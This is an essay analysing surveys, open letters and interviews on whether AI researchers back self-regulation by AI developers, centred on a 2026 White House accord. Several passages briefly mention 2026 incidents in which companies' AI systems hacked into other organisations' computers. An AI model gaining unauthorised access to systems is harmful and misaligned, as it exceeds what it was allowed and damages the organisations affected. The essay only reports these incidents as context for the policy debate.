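# Do AI Researchers Support Self-Regulation by AI Developers? Surveys, Open Letters, Interviews and How to Read Them

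## What self-regulation means and what the dispute is about

Self-regulation in AI means that companies developing AI write and enforce rules for their own work, without the force of law. Most of the largest developers have such rules. They test new models for dangerous abilities, publish safety policies, and sometimes promise governments to keep doing both. Whether this is enough is a central question in AI policy, and people on several sides claim the support of AI researchers, meaning those who publish or work on AI methods. Some writers say experts agree that companies cannot regulate themselves, while others dispute that experts agree on this.

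It is hard to tell whether researchers support self-regulation, partly because their opinions reach the public through surveys, open letters, individual statements and interviews, which differ greatly in how much they can show. People also use "self-regulation" for arrangements in which the state plays quite different roles, and "researchers reject self-regulation" has at least five possible meanings.

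### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce the rules for AI development, individually or through an industry body, and the rules have no legal force. Under co-regulation, companies write or administer the rules, while a government sets the aims and can enforce the rules. Under government regulation, a state, or several states acting together, sets and enforces binding rules.

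These kinds of regulation differ in what happens to a company that breaks a rule. If only its own board or its competitors can respond, the arrangement is self-regulation, even if politicians publicly supported it. If an official can fine the company for breaking a rule that industry wrote, it is co-regulation. General laws, such as those against fraud, apply whether or not anyone has regulated AI, so their existence does not by itself turn a voluntary pledge into government regulation.

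### The White House accord of September 2026

The most prominent current example of self-regulation is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page document that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. It is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The company signatories were four chief executives, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some reports, including one in the Egyptian outlet El Balad, describe an agreement with about twenty executives, but that number probably includes guests at the meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his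 ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD among those who attended but did not sign.

Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social, and ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. The core is a list of "four layers of controls and audits" for each company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most capable general AI systems:

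1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack into technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
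4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and wrote that putting the steps into law may make sense over time.

ANI reported that companies "must" implement the four layers, but the accord's wording is softer. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies at the US Treasury, examines it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signers "believe" that each company "should" implement the layers, and Martin found the word "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. His reading is a little severe, since the closing lines that ANI quotes describe the companies as committed to the controls, but that commitment came with no date or penalty. Martin finds the accord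 less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023.

No law enforces the accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certification and no named auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to a same-day report by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, likes the accord for much the same reason, welcoming it as a path toward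 a standard of self-regulation, though with questions still open.

The White House announced the deadlines later, on December 3, 2026, after officials met the six companies. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to *EUA*, a report by the Brazilian outlet TNOnline.

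The accord is not co-regulation by the test above, because it gives no official the power to penalise a company for skipping its audit, although the president's signature and the White House's announcement of deadlines make it look like co-regulation. However, US law forbids deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises an audit and never has one could be in breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports. If the commission began to treat the accord's contents as promises to consumers, the arrangement would move toward co-regulation without a new statute. A proposal from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna would move it further in that direction. Khanna welcomed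 the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

### The claim of an expert consensus

Long before the accord, campaigners for regulation were saying that experts had already decided in favor of it. In a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, Anthony Aguirre wrote, "The public and expert consensus is loud and clear: Regulate AI now." Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology.

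The sentence makes two claims, one about the public and one about experts, but the evidence immediately after it covers only the public. Aguirre writes, without naming the poll, that 82% of voters do not trust companies to self-regulate and that a bipartisan majority want the government to step in. Other polling from the period makes the 82% figure plausible. In an online panel of 1,053 people surveyed by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) on May 3, 73% agreed with a similar statement, that tech executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" (the results give no year, but the questions suggest 2023 or 2024). Both polls surveyed the public, so neither establishes what researchers think.

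For the expert half, the reader has to look elsewhere in the piece, and finds:

- a letter from March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest AI systems, with over 30,000 signatures, of which Aguirre attributes more than 3,000 to experts and more than 2,000 to industry leaders;
- a second letter, signed by hundreds of experts and company leaders, on the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction;
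- unnamed "pioneers" of the field who have spoken about the risks, some of them with regret for their life's work;
- a warning from Amodei that chatbots could help criminals make biological weapons within two to three years.

Three thousand experts who sign a call for a pause are plainly worried. But a consensus is agreement by a large majority of a defined group on a stated proposition, and Aguirre specifies neither the group nor its size, so readers cannot tell what share of it signed. The proposition also shifts, because someone can believe that AI might cause extinction without having a settled view on whether companies or governments should write the rules. Aguirre cites no survey of researchers, although Axios surveyed computer science professors about regulation that same year.

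Aguirre may be right about what experts believe, but the piece does not establish it. People who deny the consensus also need evidence, and a couple of researchers who disagree are not enough. For example, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote two University of Southern California academics who appear to disagree about self-regulation but may differ very little. Shri Narayanan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, said that the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Robin Jia, an assistant professor of computer science, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and pointed to recent incidents in which companies' AI systems had hacked into other organisations. Narayanan did not say that voluntary rules are sufficient, and Jia, in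 the remarks quoted, did not call for a law.

### Five propositions that people run together

At least five separate claims can hide behind "experts say AI companies can't regulate themselves":

1. Companies should adopt no safety rules of their own.
2. Companies' own rules are not enough.
3. Companies cannot be trusted.
4. Governments should regulate AI development.
5. A particular bill should pass.

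A hypothetical professor who studies how to test language models for dangerous abilities wants companies to have safety rules, because they can change a test within a week of discovering a new problem, which a legislature cannot do. She therefore rejects the first claim. She accepts that such rules are not enough, because a company that spends six months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. She knows many people on the companies' safety teams, thinks they are honest, and would not say that their employers cannot be trusted. She wants governments to regulate, but she opposes the bill before her own legislature because it would regulate models according to the computing power used to train them, which she considers a poor guide to danger.

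This woman's views are ordinary, and any of them could become a headline. A pollster would count her as a supporter of the companies if he asked only about trust, and as a critic of self-regulation if he asked only about government regulation. The bill's opponents could truthfully cite her as a researcher who opposes the bill.

Getting from any of these claims to the next takes an extra premise. To conclude that governments should regulate because companies' rules fall short, one has to think that governments would improve on those rules and that courts or insurers would not do the job better. Distrust of companies can even be a reason to oppose regulation. Baker Botts notes that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A researcher who shares that suspicion might distrust the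 laws companies ask for because they distrust the companies.

"Cannot be trusted" also has two senses. It can mean that executives are dishonest, or that honest executives will cut corners under competition. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, relies only on the second. Even if the leaders sincerely believe they should slow down, Martin writes, whether they do so depends on whether safety failures can be made to do them more harm than falling behind.

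A yes-or-no question would hide how some people combine these claims. In mid-September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the most effective way to slow development was to regulate every frontier AI company in the United States, with transparency rules, outside audits and evaluators permanently placed inside the companies. Two weeks later Amodei signed the voluntary accord. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* describes both events. A person can consistently support a voluntary rule now and want a binding one later.

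Public opinion shows a similar gap between distrust of AI companies and support for regulating them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, while 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to El Balad. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of the sample wanted mandatory standards without reporting that distrust. Researchers may well divide differently, but there is no reason to assume that their answers to one question determine their answers to the other.

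### Who counts as a researcher

Four groups appear in this debate under the name of AI researchers.

Academic authors, such as Narayanan and Jia, work at universities and publish on AI methods. They are the easiest to find because conferences and journals print their names. Many of them work on problems far from the most capable models, such as medical imaging or robot arms. Industry authors also publish, but they work for companies. Their employers may not be the companies the dispute is about, since banks and carmakers also employ people who write AI papers.

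Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, are best placed to see whether a company follows its own rules. They also have salaries, shares and colleagues to consider. Many publish little, so surveys that recruit from published papers will miss them. Not all of them are content with self-regulation. In 2026 employees of AI companies wrote an open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes that letter as its starting point.

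Safety specialists study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and they work in universities, companies and non-profits. They have usually thought longest about what could go wrong, but many chose the field because they were already worried, so their average opinion is a poor estimate of the average among all AI researchers. The four groups overlap. A safety specialist at Anthropic who publishes papers, for example, belongs to three of them.

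Journalists often use "expert" even more broadly. Nautilus reported that "AI experts and commentators" mocked the accord, and quoted four critics: the psychologist Gary Marcus, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky and the safety advocate Jeff Ladish, who wrote that "Self-regulation isn't working." Marcus and Ladish might qualify as AI researchers under a generous definition, but Weatherall and Jarovsky would not, so their views are not evidence of what AI researchers think. A law professor may still have better grounds than someone who trains neural networks for judging whether companies keep voluntary promises, because that question is as much about law and institutions as about machine learning.

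## Surveys that ask researchers who should regulate AI

Two surveys come closest to the question. In 2023 the news outlet Axios and its partners asked American computer science professors who should regulate AI, and about 79% named some public body. In 2022 a group of language-technology researchers asked their colleagues whether governments should regulate the systems they build, and 41% agreed. The published results of an October 2026 survey cover how fast AI development should go, but not who should set the rules.

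The two questions differ in almost every respect, so the gap between 79% and 41% may not reflect a disagreement between two sets of experts or a large change of opinion within a year.

### The Axios survey of computer science professors

Axios ran its survey with Generation Lab, a polling company, and two institutes at Syracuse University. Generation Lab emailed an online questionnaire between July 14 and August 6, 2023. The 213 professors who answered came from 65 of the top 100 American computer science programs, as ranked by SCImago. The table combines the results in Axios' *Exclusive survey* with two more answers that Loughlin (2023) reported for Syracuse University in *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI*. The head counts are approximate.

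| Who should regulate AI? | Share | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| A new federal agency, a "Department of AI" | 37% | 79 |
| A global organisation or treaty | 22% | 47 |
| Congress | 16% | 34 |
| The White House | 4% | 9 |
| The private sector | 3% | 6 |
| Nobody, because AI cannot be regulated | 14% | 30 |
| Nobody, because AI should not be regulated | 3% | 6 |

The 3% for the private sector does not show that the other 97% oppose self-regulation, though Axios came close to reading it that way when it wrote that "Only a handful trust the private sector to self-regulate." The professors were very probably allowed only one answer, and choosing the best of several options reveals little about what someone thinks of the others. The seven shares in the table add up to 99%, which is consistent with one answer each, allowing for rounding. If the professors could have chosen several, the total would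 almost certainly have been well above 100%. Neither Axios nor Loughlin prints the wording of the question, but Loughlin describes it as being about the "best entity" to regulate AI.

A professor might want companies to test their models under their own rules this year and Congress to set up an agency that takes over the job later. If a survey allows only one answer and she ticks the agency, the results won't show her support for the companies' rules. A professor who favors co-regulation would probably tick the agency too.

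The 17% who named no regulator are also hard to classify. The 14% who said that AI cannot be regulated were describing what is possible, not what they would prefer. Some of them may think voluntary restraint by companies is the only restraint available, and others may expect companies to fail as badly as governments. The six or so professors who said that AI should not be regulated are easier to interpret, because without regulation companies would set their own rules. Counting them as supporters of self-regulation raises the 3% to 6%. It would be accurate to add the 14% as well and report that one professor in five did not choose a public regulator, but some of those professors may not support self-regulation.

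Still, the survey is decent evidence that very few of these professors thought in the summer of 2023 that industry was the best regulator of AI. Even with a random sample of 213 from a large population, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, far short of a majority. The 79% who preferred a federal agency probably believe that self-regulation is not enough, since otherwise they would see little point in having the agency. The table doesn't show whether they think self-regulation is useless or better than nothing.

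The researchers agreed much less about what regulation should look like. No regulator had majority support, and the options overlap, because only Congress could create a Department of AI. Generation Lab (2023) also offered respondents a choice of regulatory strategies, such as liability frameworks, which settle who pays for damage, and "human-in-the-loop" requirements, which keep a person in charge of an AI system's decisions. No strategy attracted more than 16%.

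It is also unclear what the professors wanted regulated. In a second wave from October 25 to 30, 2023, Axios and its partners asked 216 professors which aspect of AI regulation should be the top priority. Misinformation came first with 34% and national security second with 20%, according to Axios' *Expert survey* (2023). If the summer's respondents had similar priorities, many who chose a Department of AI may have been thinking about fake videos. The White House accord of 2026 instead deals with how companies test and control their most capable models.

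In the October wave, 56% of the professors also called the leaders of AI companies "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. Axios connected this result with the suspicion that large companies want rules in order to shut out smaller competitors. The result is very weak evidence about who the professors think should regulate, because distrust of this kind can lead a person to favor regulation or to oppose it. The Pew Research Center later asked a larger group of experts about trust.

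Axios called the respondents "AI experts", but Generation Lab had recruited professors of computer science and engineering. The sample could therefore include specialists in databases or computer graphics, but not engineers who train models at OpenAI. The recruitment method was sounder than in many surveys of experts. Generation Lab builds its sampling frame, the list from which it draws invitees, by working through American universities from the most selective downwards and collecting scholars' contact details. Nobody can volunteer, and those who complete a survey receive a fee, according to Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*. In its press release, the company calls the 213 respondents a "representative sample" but doesn't say how many professors it invited.

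The survey's documentation has small errors. Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey*, the download page for the summer data, gives 218 respondents instead of 213. The list of participating universities includes the University of North Carolina School of the Arts, a conservatory, presumably by mistake for the university's Chapel Hill campus. Neither error affects the main results, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two.

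### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The other direct question comes from a survey that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) designed for their own field. NLP is the branch of AI that deals with human language, and today's chatbots grew out of it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports what respondents thought about 32 contested statements. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

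The survey used a stricter definition of a researcher than Axios did. It required people to have co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this condition, about 5% of the 6,323 who were eligible. Among these researchers, 73% worked or studied at universities and 22% worked in industry. A third were doctoral students, whom a survey of professors would have missed.

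Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. The team left out a neutral option to push people toward one side, but respondents could also answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to say. The published percentages combine full and weak agreement and leave out everyone who did not take a side.

Item 6-8 reads, "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments." Michael and colleagues report that 41% of those who took a side agreed and 59% disagreed at least weakly. They intended it as a weak statement that anyone who wanted any government rules for such systems could accept. If respondents read it that way, the result is remarkable, because most of those who took a side in 2022 would have wanted no government rules for NLP systems.

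The respondents' comments suggest that many of them read the item differently. They wrote that the answer depended on the use, on whether the item meant development or deployment, and on whether general laws about data privacy or energy use counted. Much of the difficulty arises because the item joins development and deployment with "and". A researcher who wants the state to control how hospitals use language models, but not to decide which models a laboratory may train, accepts half of the statement and has to choose whether to count that as agreement or disagreement. Michael and colleagues concluded only that respondents were generally sceptical of government regulation, and the item doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

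The 59% also does not measure support for self-regulation, because item 6-8 does not mention companies. On an item that does, 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence in guiding the field, including 82% of the academics and 58% of those in industry. If nearly everyone took a side on both items, at least 33% of the sample (74 + 59 − 100) thought both that companies had too much influence and that governments should not regulate. "Influence" here means influence over the direction of research, which is a different matter from safety rules. Even so, these respondents do not fit into a debate between supporters of industry and supporters of regulation. Some may have put more hope in professional ethics, since 59% of respondents agreed on another item that it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use for harm.

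The 41% figure easily changes meaning when others repeat it. *Survey*, a news digest from Improve the News, reports "just 41% of researchers believing AI should be regulated". This broadens the finding from language researchers to all researchers and from language systems to AI, and it leaves out governments. The omission of governments matters most here, because someone who wants companies to regulate themselves also believes, in a sense, that AI should be regulated.

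### What researchers think their colleagues think

The NLP survey is called a "metasurvey" because, after each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict what share of the field would agree with each one. The answers to these unusual questions show whether researchers know their colleagues' opinions. This matters because many claims of expert consensus rest on somebody's impression of the field.

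Respondents chose one of five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The team then replaced each answer with the midpoint of its range and averaged the midpoints across respondents. For example, if half the respondents had chosen 20–40% and half 40–60%, the predicted share would be 40%.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more data and computing power. The survey asked whether existing techniques, scaled up with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree with this strong claim, but 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling had given a false picture of what the field believed.

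Guessing could also explain the 30-point error. Someone who picks one of the five ranges at random will predict 50% on average, and the average prediction was 47%. Michael and colleagues note that the predictions on scaling varied a lot, and that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. So the error could come from a widespread false belief, from ignorance of what colleagues thought, or from some of each. In any of these cases, researchers' impressions of the field did not reliably reflect their colleagues' views.

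The respondents' average prediction was much more accurate for government regulation, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. 31% of them expected at most 20% of their colleagues to agree. If the overall average was about 41%, and we count the 0–20% range as 10%, the other respondents must have predicted about 55% on average, a small majority in favor (0.31 × 10 + 0.69 × 55 ≈ 41). The first group's guesses were too low, and the second group's were too high on average.

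More confident respondents did not predict more accurately either. The 5% who felt completely confident in their predictions missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, the worst result of any group. Those who felt only slightly confident did best, missing by 18.5 points. The completely confident group had only about 16 people, so this doesn't show that confidence makes people worse at predicting. But a researcher who says that everyone in the field knows companies cannot regulate themselves, or that nobody serious wants government involved, may be guessing.

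### Why 79% and 41% are hard to compare

Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people signed the 2023 pause letter, so opinion may well have changed. The respondents also differed. The first survey covered people who had written language papers, mostly in the United States but also in many other countries, while the second covered professors at American universities in any area of computer science.

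The thing to be regulated also changed. In early 2022, "NLP systems" brought to mind translation tools and search engines as well as large language models, and people could reasonably doubt that a translation tool needs a regulator. In the summer of 2023, "AI" suggested something much more powerful.

The two surveys also asked the question in different forms. The Axios survey listed several institutions, and a professor with no strong opinion could reject them all only by asserting that AI cannot or should not be regulated. A language researcher with equally weak views could tick "weakly disagree" in the other survey. The Axios form probably counted more people with weak views as supporting regulation, although nobody has tested this by giving both versions to the same group. So these two figures don't establish that support for regulation nearly doubled in a year, and it may have grown a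 lot or hardly at all.

### Surveys from 2026

Cybernews, an online publication, ran the October 2026 survey, questioning 103 researchers between October 1 and 9. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and papers not yet peer-reviewed also counted. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America, so the group was far less American than those in the other two surveys.

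Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages fit 102 answers, with 40 for slowing, 16 for a pause and 26 for no change. Playtech does not report the other 20 answers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same survey and writes that more than half favor "slowing or stopping" frontier development. The first two groups add up to 55%, but the pause in Playtech's account is temporary, so "stopping" is a little strong. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the result leaves open whether a majority of researchers favor slowing or pausing.

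The timing may have affected the answers too. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* notes that the results came amid rising tension over AI safety, revived by Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Researchers who answered in those weeks may have been more worried than they would have been in the spring.

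Neither Playtech nor Alliancy mentions a question about who should regulate AI, and answers to the question about pace don't show what researchers think about that. Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, which would be self-regulation, or a law or treaty could force them to. A researcher who is happy with the current pace may still want compulsory audits, since audits need not slow development much.

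Cybernews also asked a question that bears on self-regulation less directly: what is the greatest risk of the next ten years? Misuse of AI by people was chosen by 37.9%, structural effects such as the concentration of power in a few companies or institutions by 28.2%, and AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend by 20.4%. A company can write sensible rules against misuse, and has some reason to, because it does not want criminals as customers. It seems much less likely to write rules against its own growing power. The people who chose structural effects therefore have an obvious reason to doubt self-regulation, though this is an inference from the risk they chose.

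In an earlier survey of AI researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) covered in April, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. Rejecting "as quickly as possible" should be easier than asking for a slowdown, since even someone content with the present speed can reject it. Yet a smaller share did so than favored a slowdown or a pause in the Cybernews survey. Support for slowing down may have grown between the two surveys, but the samples differ too much to establish this.

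In a 2026 study, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts to assess a range of risks from AI. There were 272 participants, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave primary responsibility for addressing the risks to frontier developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The professors in the Axios survey had to choose between companies and governments, and a single-choice question like that can hide the view that both are responsible. Holding developers responsible is also different from saying they should make the rules. A construction firm is responsible for the safety of its scaffolding, but it must still build it to legal standards and have it inspected. An expert who holds AI developers responsible might want the same for them.

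Some recent surveys of "experts" did not ask AI researchers. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* describes a Council on Foreign Relations survey of foreign policy experts, published in 2026. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. People who expect governments to fall behind do not necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. The same experts listed regulatory capture among their top concerns, fearing that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Some of the professors who told Axios in 2023 that AI cannot be regulated may have held similar views.

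### How the same opinion would show up in each survey

To show what the two direct questions measured, the table lists a few opinions a researcher might hold and how someone with each opinion would probably have answered. It leaves out the Cybernews question about pace because people with any of these opinions could have given any answer to it.

| Opinion | Axios, 2023 | NLP Metasurvey, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
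| Companies' own rules are enough | Private sector, or "should not be regulated" | Disagree |
| Companies should write the rules and a government should enforce them | Probably a federal agency | Agree |
| Governments ought to regulate but are not capable of it | "Cannot be regulated" | Either side |
| Laws should cover how people use AI, and companies should set the rules for developing it | A federal agency or Congress | Weakly agree or weakly disagree |

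A researcher who holds the last opinion supports self-regulation in exactly the area that the White House accord covers, the development of frontier models, but Axios would have counted that researcher among the 79% who chose a public regulator.

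## Surveys that ask researchers whether they trust companies and governments

Questions about trust measure how well researchers expect companies and governments to handle AI. The answers don't show who researchers want in charge, since someone can want a public regulator without expecting it to do the job well, or doubt companies but not want anyone else to take over. In a 2024 survey of AI experts in the United States, slightly more than half had little or no confidence in companies, and nearly as many said the same of the government. Experts at universities were much more likely to doubt companies than experts who worked for one.

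### A survey of American AI experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, reports the answers of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The survey ran from August 14 to October 31, 2024. The team listed 8,377 people who had published or presented at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and invited the 7,933 whose email addresses it found. About 12% of the full list completed the survey.

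People on the list only had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI to count as experts. The conferences included NeurIPS and AAAI, where researchers present technical papers, but also trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York and policy meetings such as the Summit on AI and Democracy. A bank manager who spoke about buying AI software could have taken part. Most respondents would probably count as researchers under a stricter definition too, since 66% worked at a college or university and 86% had a postgraduate education. Another 21% worked for private companies. Students made up 40% of the sample, so many of the "university experts" were presumably doctoral students.

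The survey asked whether respondents were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. McClain and colleagues report that 56% chose "not far enough". Another 21% were unsure, so at most 23% chose "too far". Among those who took a side, at least about 71% were more concerned about too little regulation. This percentage is fairer to compare with the 41% of language researchers who supported government regulation in 2022, because both exclude people who did not take a side. The questions and the respondents still differ a lot.

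People's answers depend on what they expect as well as what they want. An engineer who wants one modest law but expects none will worry about too little regulation. A professor who wants strict licensing but expects Congress to also outlaw harmless research may worry about too much. So the 56% does not show how much regulation the experts wanted. But the experts in that group probably did not want the government to stay out altogether, because then they would have no reason to fear that it would do too little.

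This reasoning only covers the use of AI, since the question did not mention development.

In response to two more questions, 55% of the experts said they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three points, so the two-point difference means little.

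The other 45% of experts include people who had only "some" confidence in companies and people who were not sure, so 45% is not the share who trust companies. Respondents could choose a great deal of confidence, quite a bit, some, not too much or none, or say that they were not sure.

"U.S. companies" is also a broad category that includes the handful of frontier developers, hospitals that buy diagnostic software, and insurers that use a model to reject claims. An expert who studies biased lending software has good reason to have little confidence in companies, but may have no opinion about how OpenAI tests its models.

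### Distrust of both companies and government

Many experts doubted companies, and many doubted the government. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, asked "Who's supposed to do it then?" when she discussed the result on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Wiblin had paraphrased the question about companies as one about confidence in them "to govern themselves". The paraphrase is natural but changes the meaning, because Pew asked whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly, without specifying under what rules. A respondent with no faith in self-regulation could still be fairly confident that companies will behave, because the threat of lawsuits keeps them careful. That respondent would count as someone who does not distrust companies.

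It is also unclear how many experts doubted both. The percentages for each question do not settle this, because they fit very different patterns of opinion:

- If nearly everyone who doubted the government also doubted companies, about 53% doubted both, 2% doubted only companies and 45% doubted neither.
- If doubts about one went with confidence in the other, about 11% doubted both, 44% doubted only companies and 42% doubted only the government.

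In the first case, half the experts want a third option or have given up on finding one. In the second, most side with either government or business, as in the familiar debate. The 11% is a minimum, calculated from the experts at universities, who made up about two thirds of the sample. Of these, 60% doubted companies and 56% doubted the government, so at least 16% (60 + 56 − 100) must have doubted both. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap in the whole sample would be around 29%.

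Even the individual answers would not reveal what people who doubted both wanted.

A doctoral student may have little confidence in companies or the government because she expects companies to cut corners and Congress to pass nothing for years. She wants a binding law as soon as possible. An engineer may give the same two answers because he agrees with her about companies and expects a federal agency to require tests that are already outdated when the rules are issued. He prefers voluntary rules as the least bad option.

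Like the student, at least 9% of the sample (56 + 53 − 100) doubted the government's ability to regulate but still worried more about too little regulation than too much. The true share is probably much higher, because people who expect the government to do too little have a reason to doubt that it will regulate effectively. Much of the "distrust of government" may therefore come from people who want more regulation.

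### Which companies and which government

The experts who doubted both US companies and the US government may have trusted other organisations. In autumn 2019, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences rated how much they trusted particular organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

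These ratings are dated, because researchers gave them three years before ChatGPT, when Anthropic and xAI did not exist. But they offer one possible answer to Yam's question. That answer is consistent with a 2023 Axios survey in which 22% of computer science professors said a global organisation or treaty should regulate AI. A researcher with that view would appear to trust no institution in a survey that asked only about American companies and the American government.

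The ratings also show that researchers trusted some technology companies more than others. This matters for self-regulation because an industry scheme can fail if even one major member is careless. Suppose a researcher trusts four of the six companies that signed the White House accord. If the other two skip their audits and release models sooner, the four careful companies come under pressure to do the same. The researcher could therefore report moderate confidence in AI companies on average and still expect the accord to fail.

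Confidence in "the U.S. government" depends on who runs it, and Pew finished its survey just before the 2024 presidential election. Under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats among the general public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The parties barely differed on companies, at 60% and 59%. Experts may be less partisan than the public, but their 53% still reflects views of a different administration from the one that negotiated the accord. The figure for companies depends less on who is in office, though it also predates the 2026 reports of companies' AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers.

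### Responsibility and the influence of industry

A survey by University College London (UCL) asked who should be responsible for the effects of AI. The figures on the pace of development that Tech Brew reported in 2025 come from the same survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from researchers in at least 92 countries who had written AI preprints. About 77% were at universities or research organisations. The paper dates from March 2026, but the researchers answered between June 20 and July 22, 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

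Two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for those systems' real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues had not expected so much agreement, since developers of a technology have often found it easy to blame its users. Many respondents build AI systems, so they were also accepting responsibility themselves.

The 2026 MIT study also found that experts assigned responsibility to developers, but "*held* responsible" is a stronger phrase because it requires someone to enforce that responsibility. That could be a regulator with the power to fine, a court that awards damages under existing law, or a professional body that expels members. A researcher could fully agree with the statement while opposing every AI bill now before Congress and believing that ordinary lawsuits will keep developers careful.

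"The people who create AI systems" might also mean either companies or their employees. In 2026, YouGov asked the British public who was most accountable for AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. It found that 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. If the researchers in the UCL survey made the same distinction, some of those who disagreed with the statement may have objected to blaming individuals but been willing to hold the company responsible.

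Most UCL respondents also agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Most of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 had made a similar complaint about private firms. The UCL survey covered a larger and more international group from several branches of AI, but both results concern what gets researched, not safety rules.

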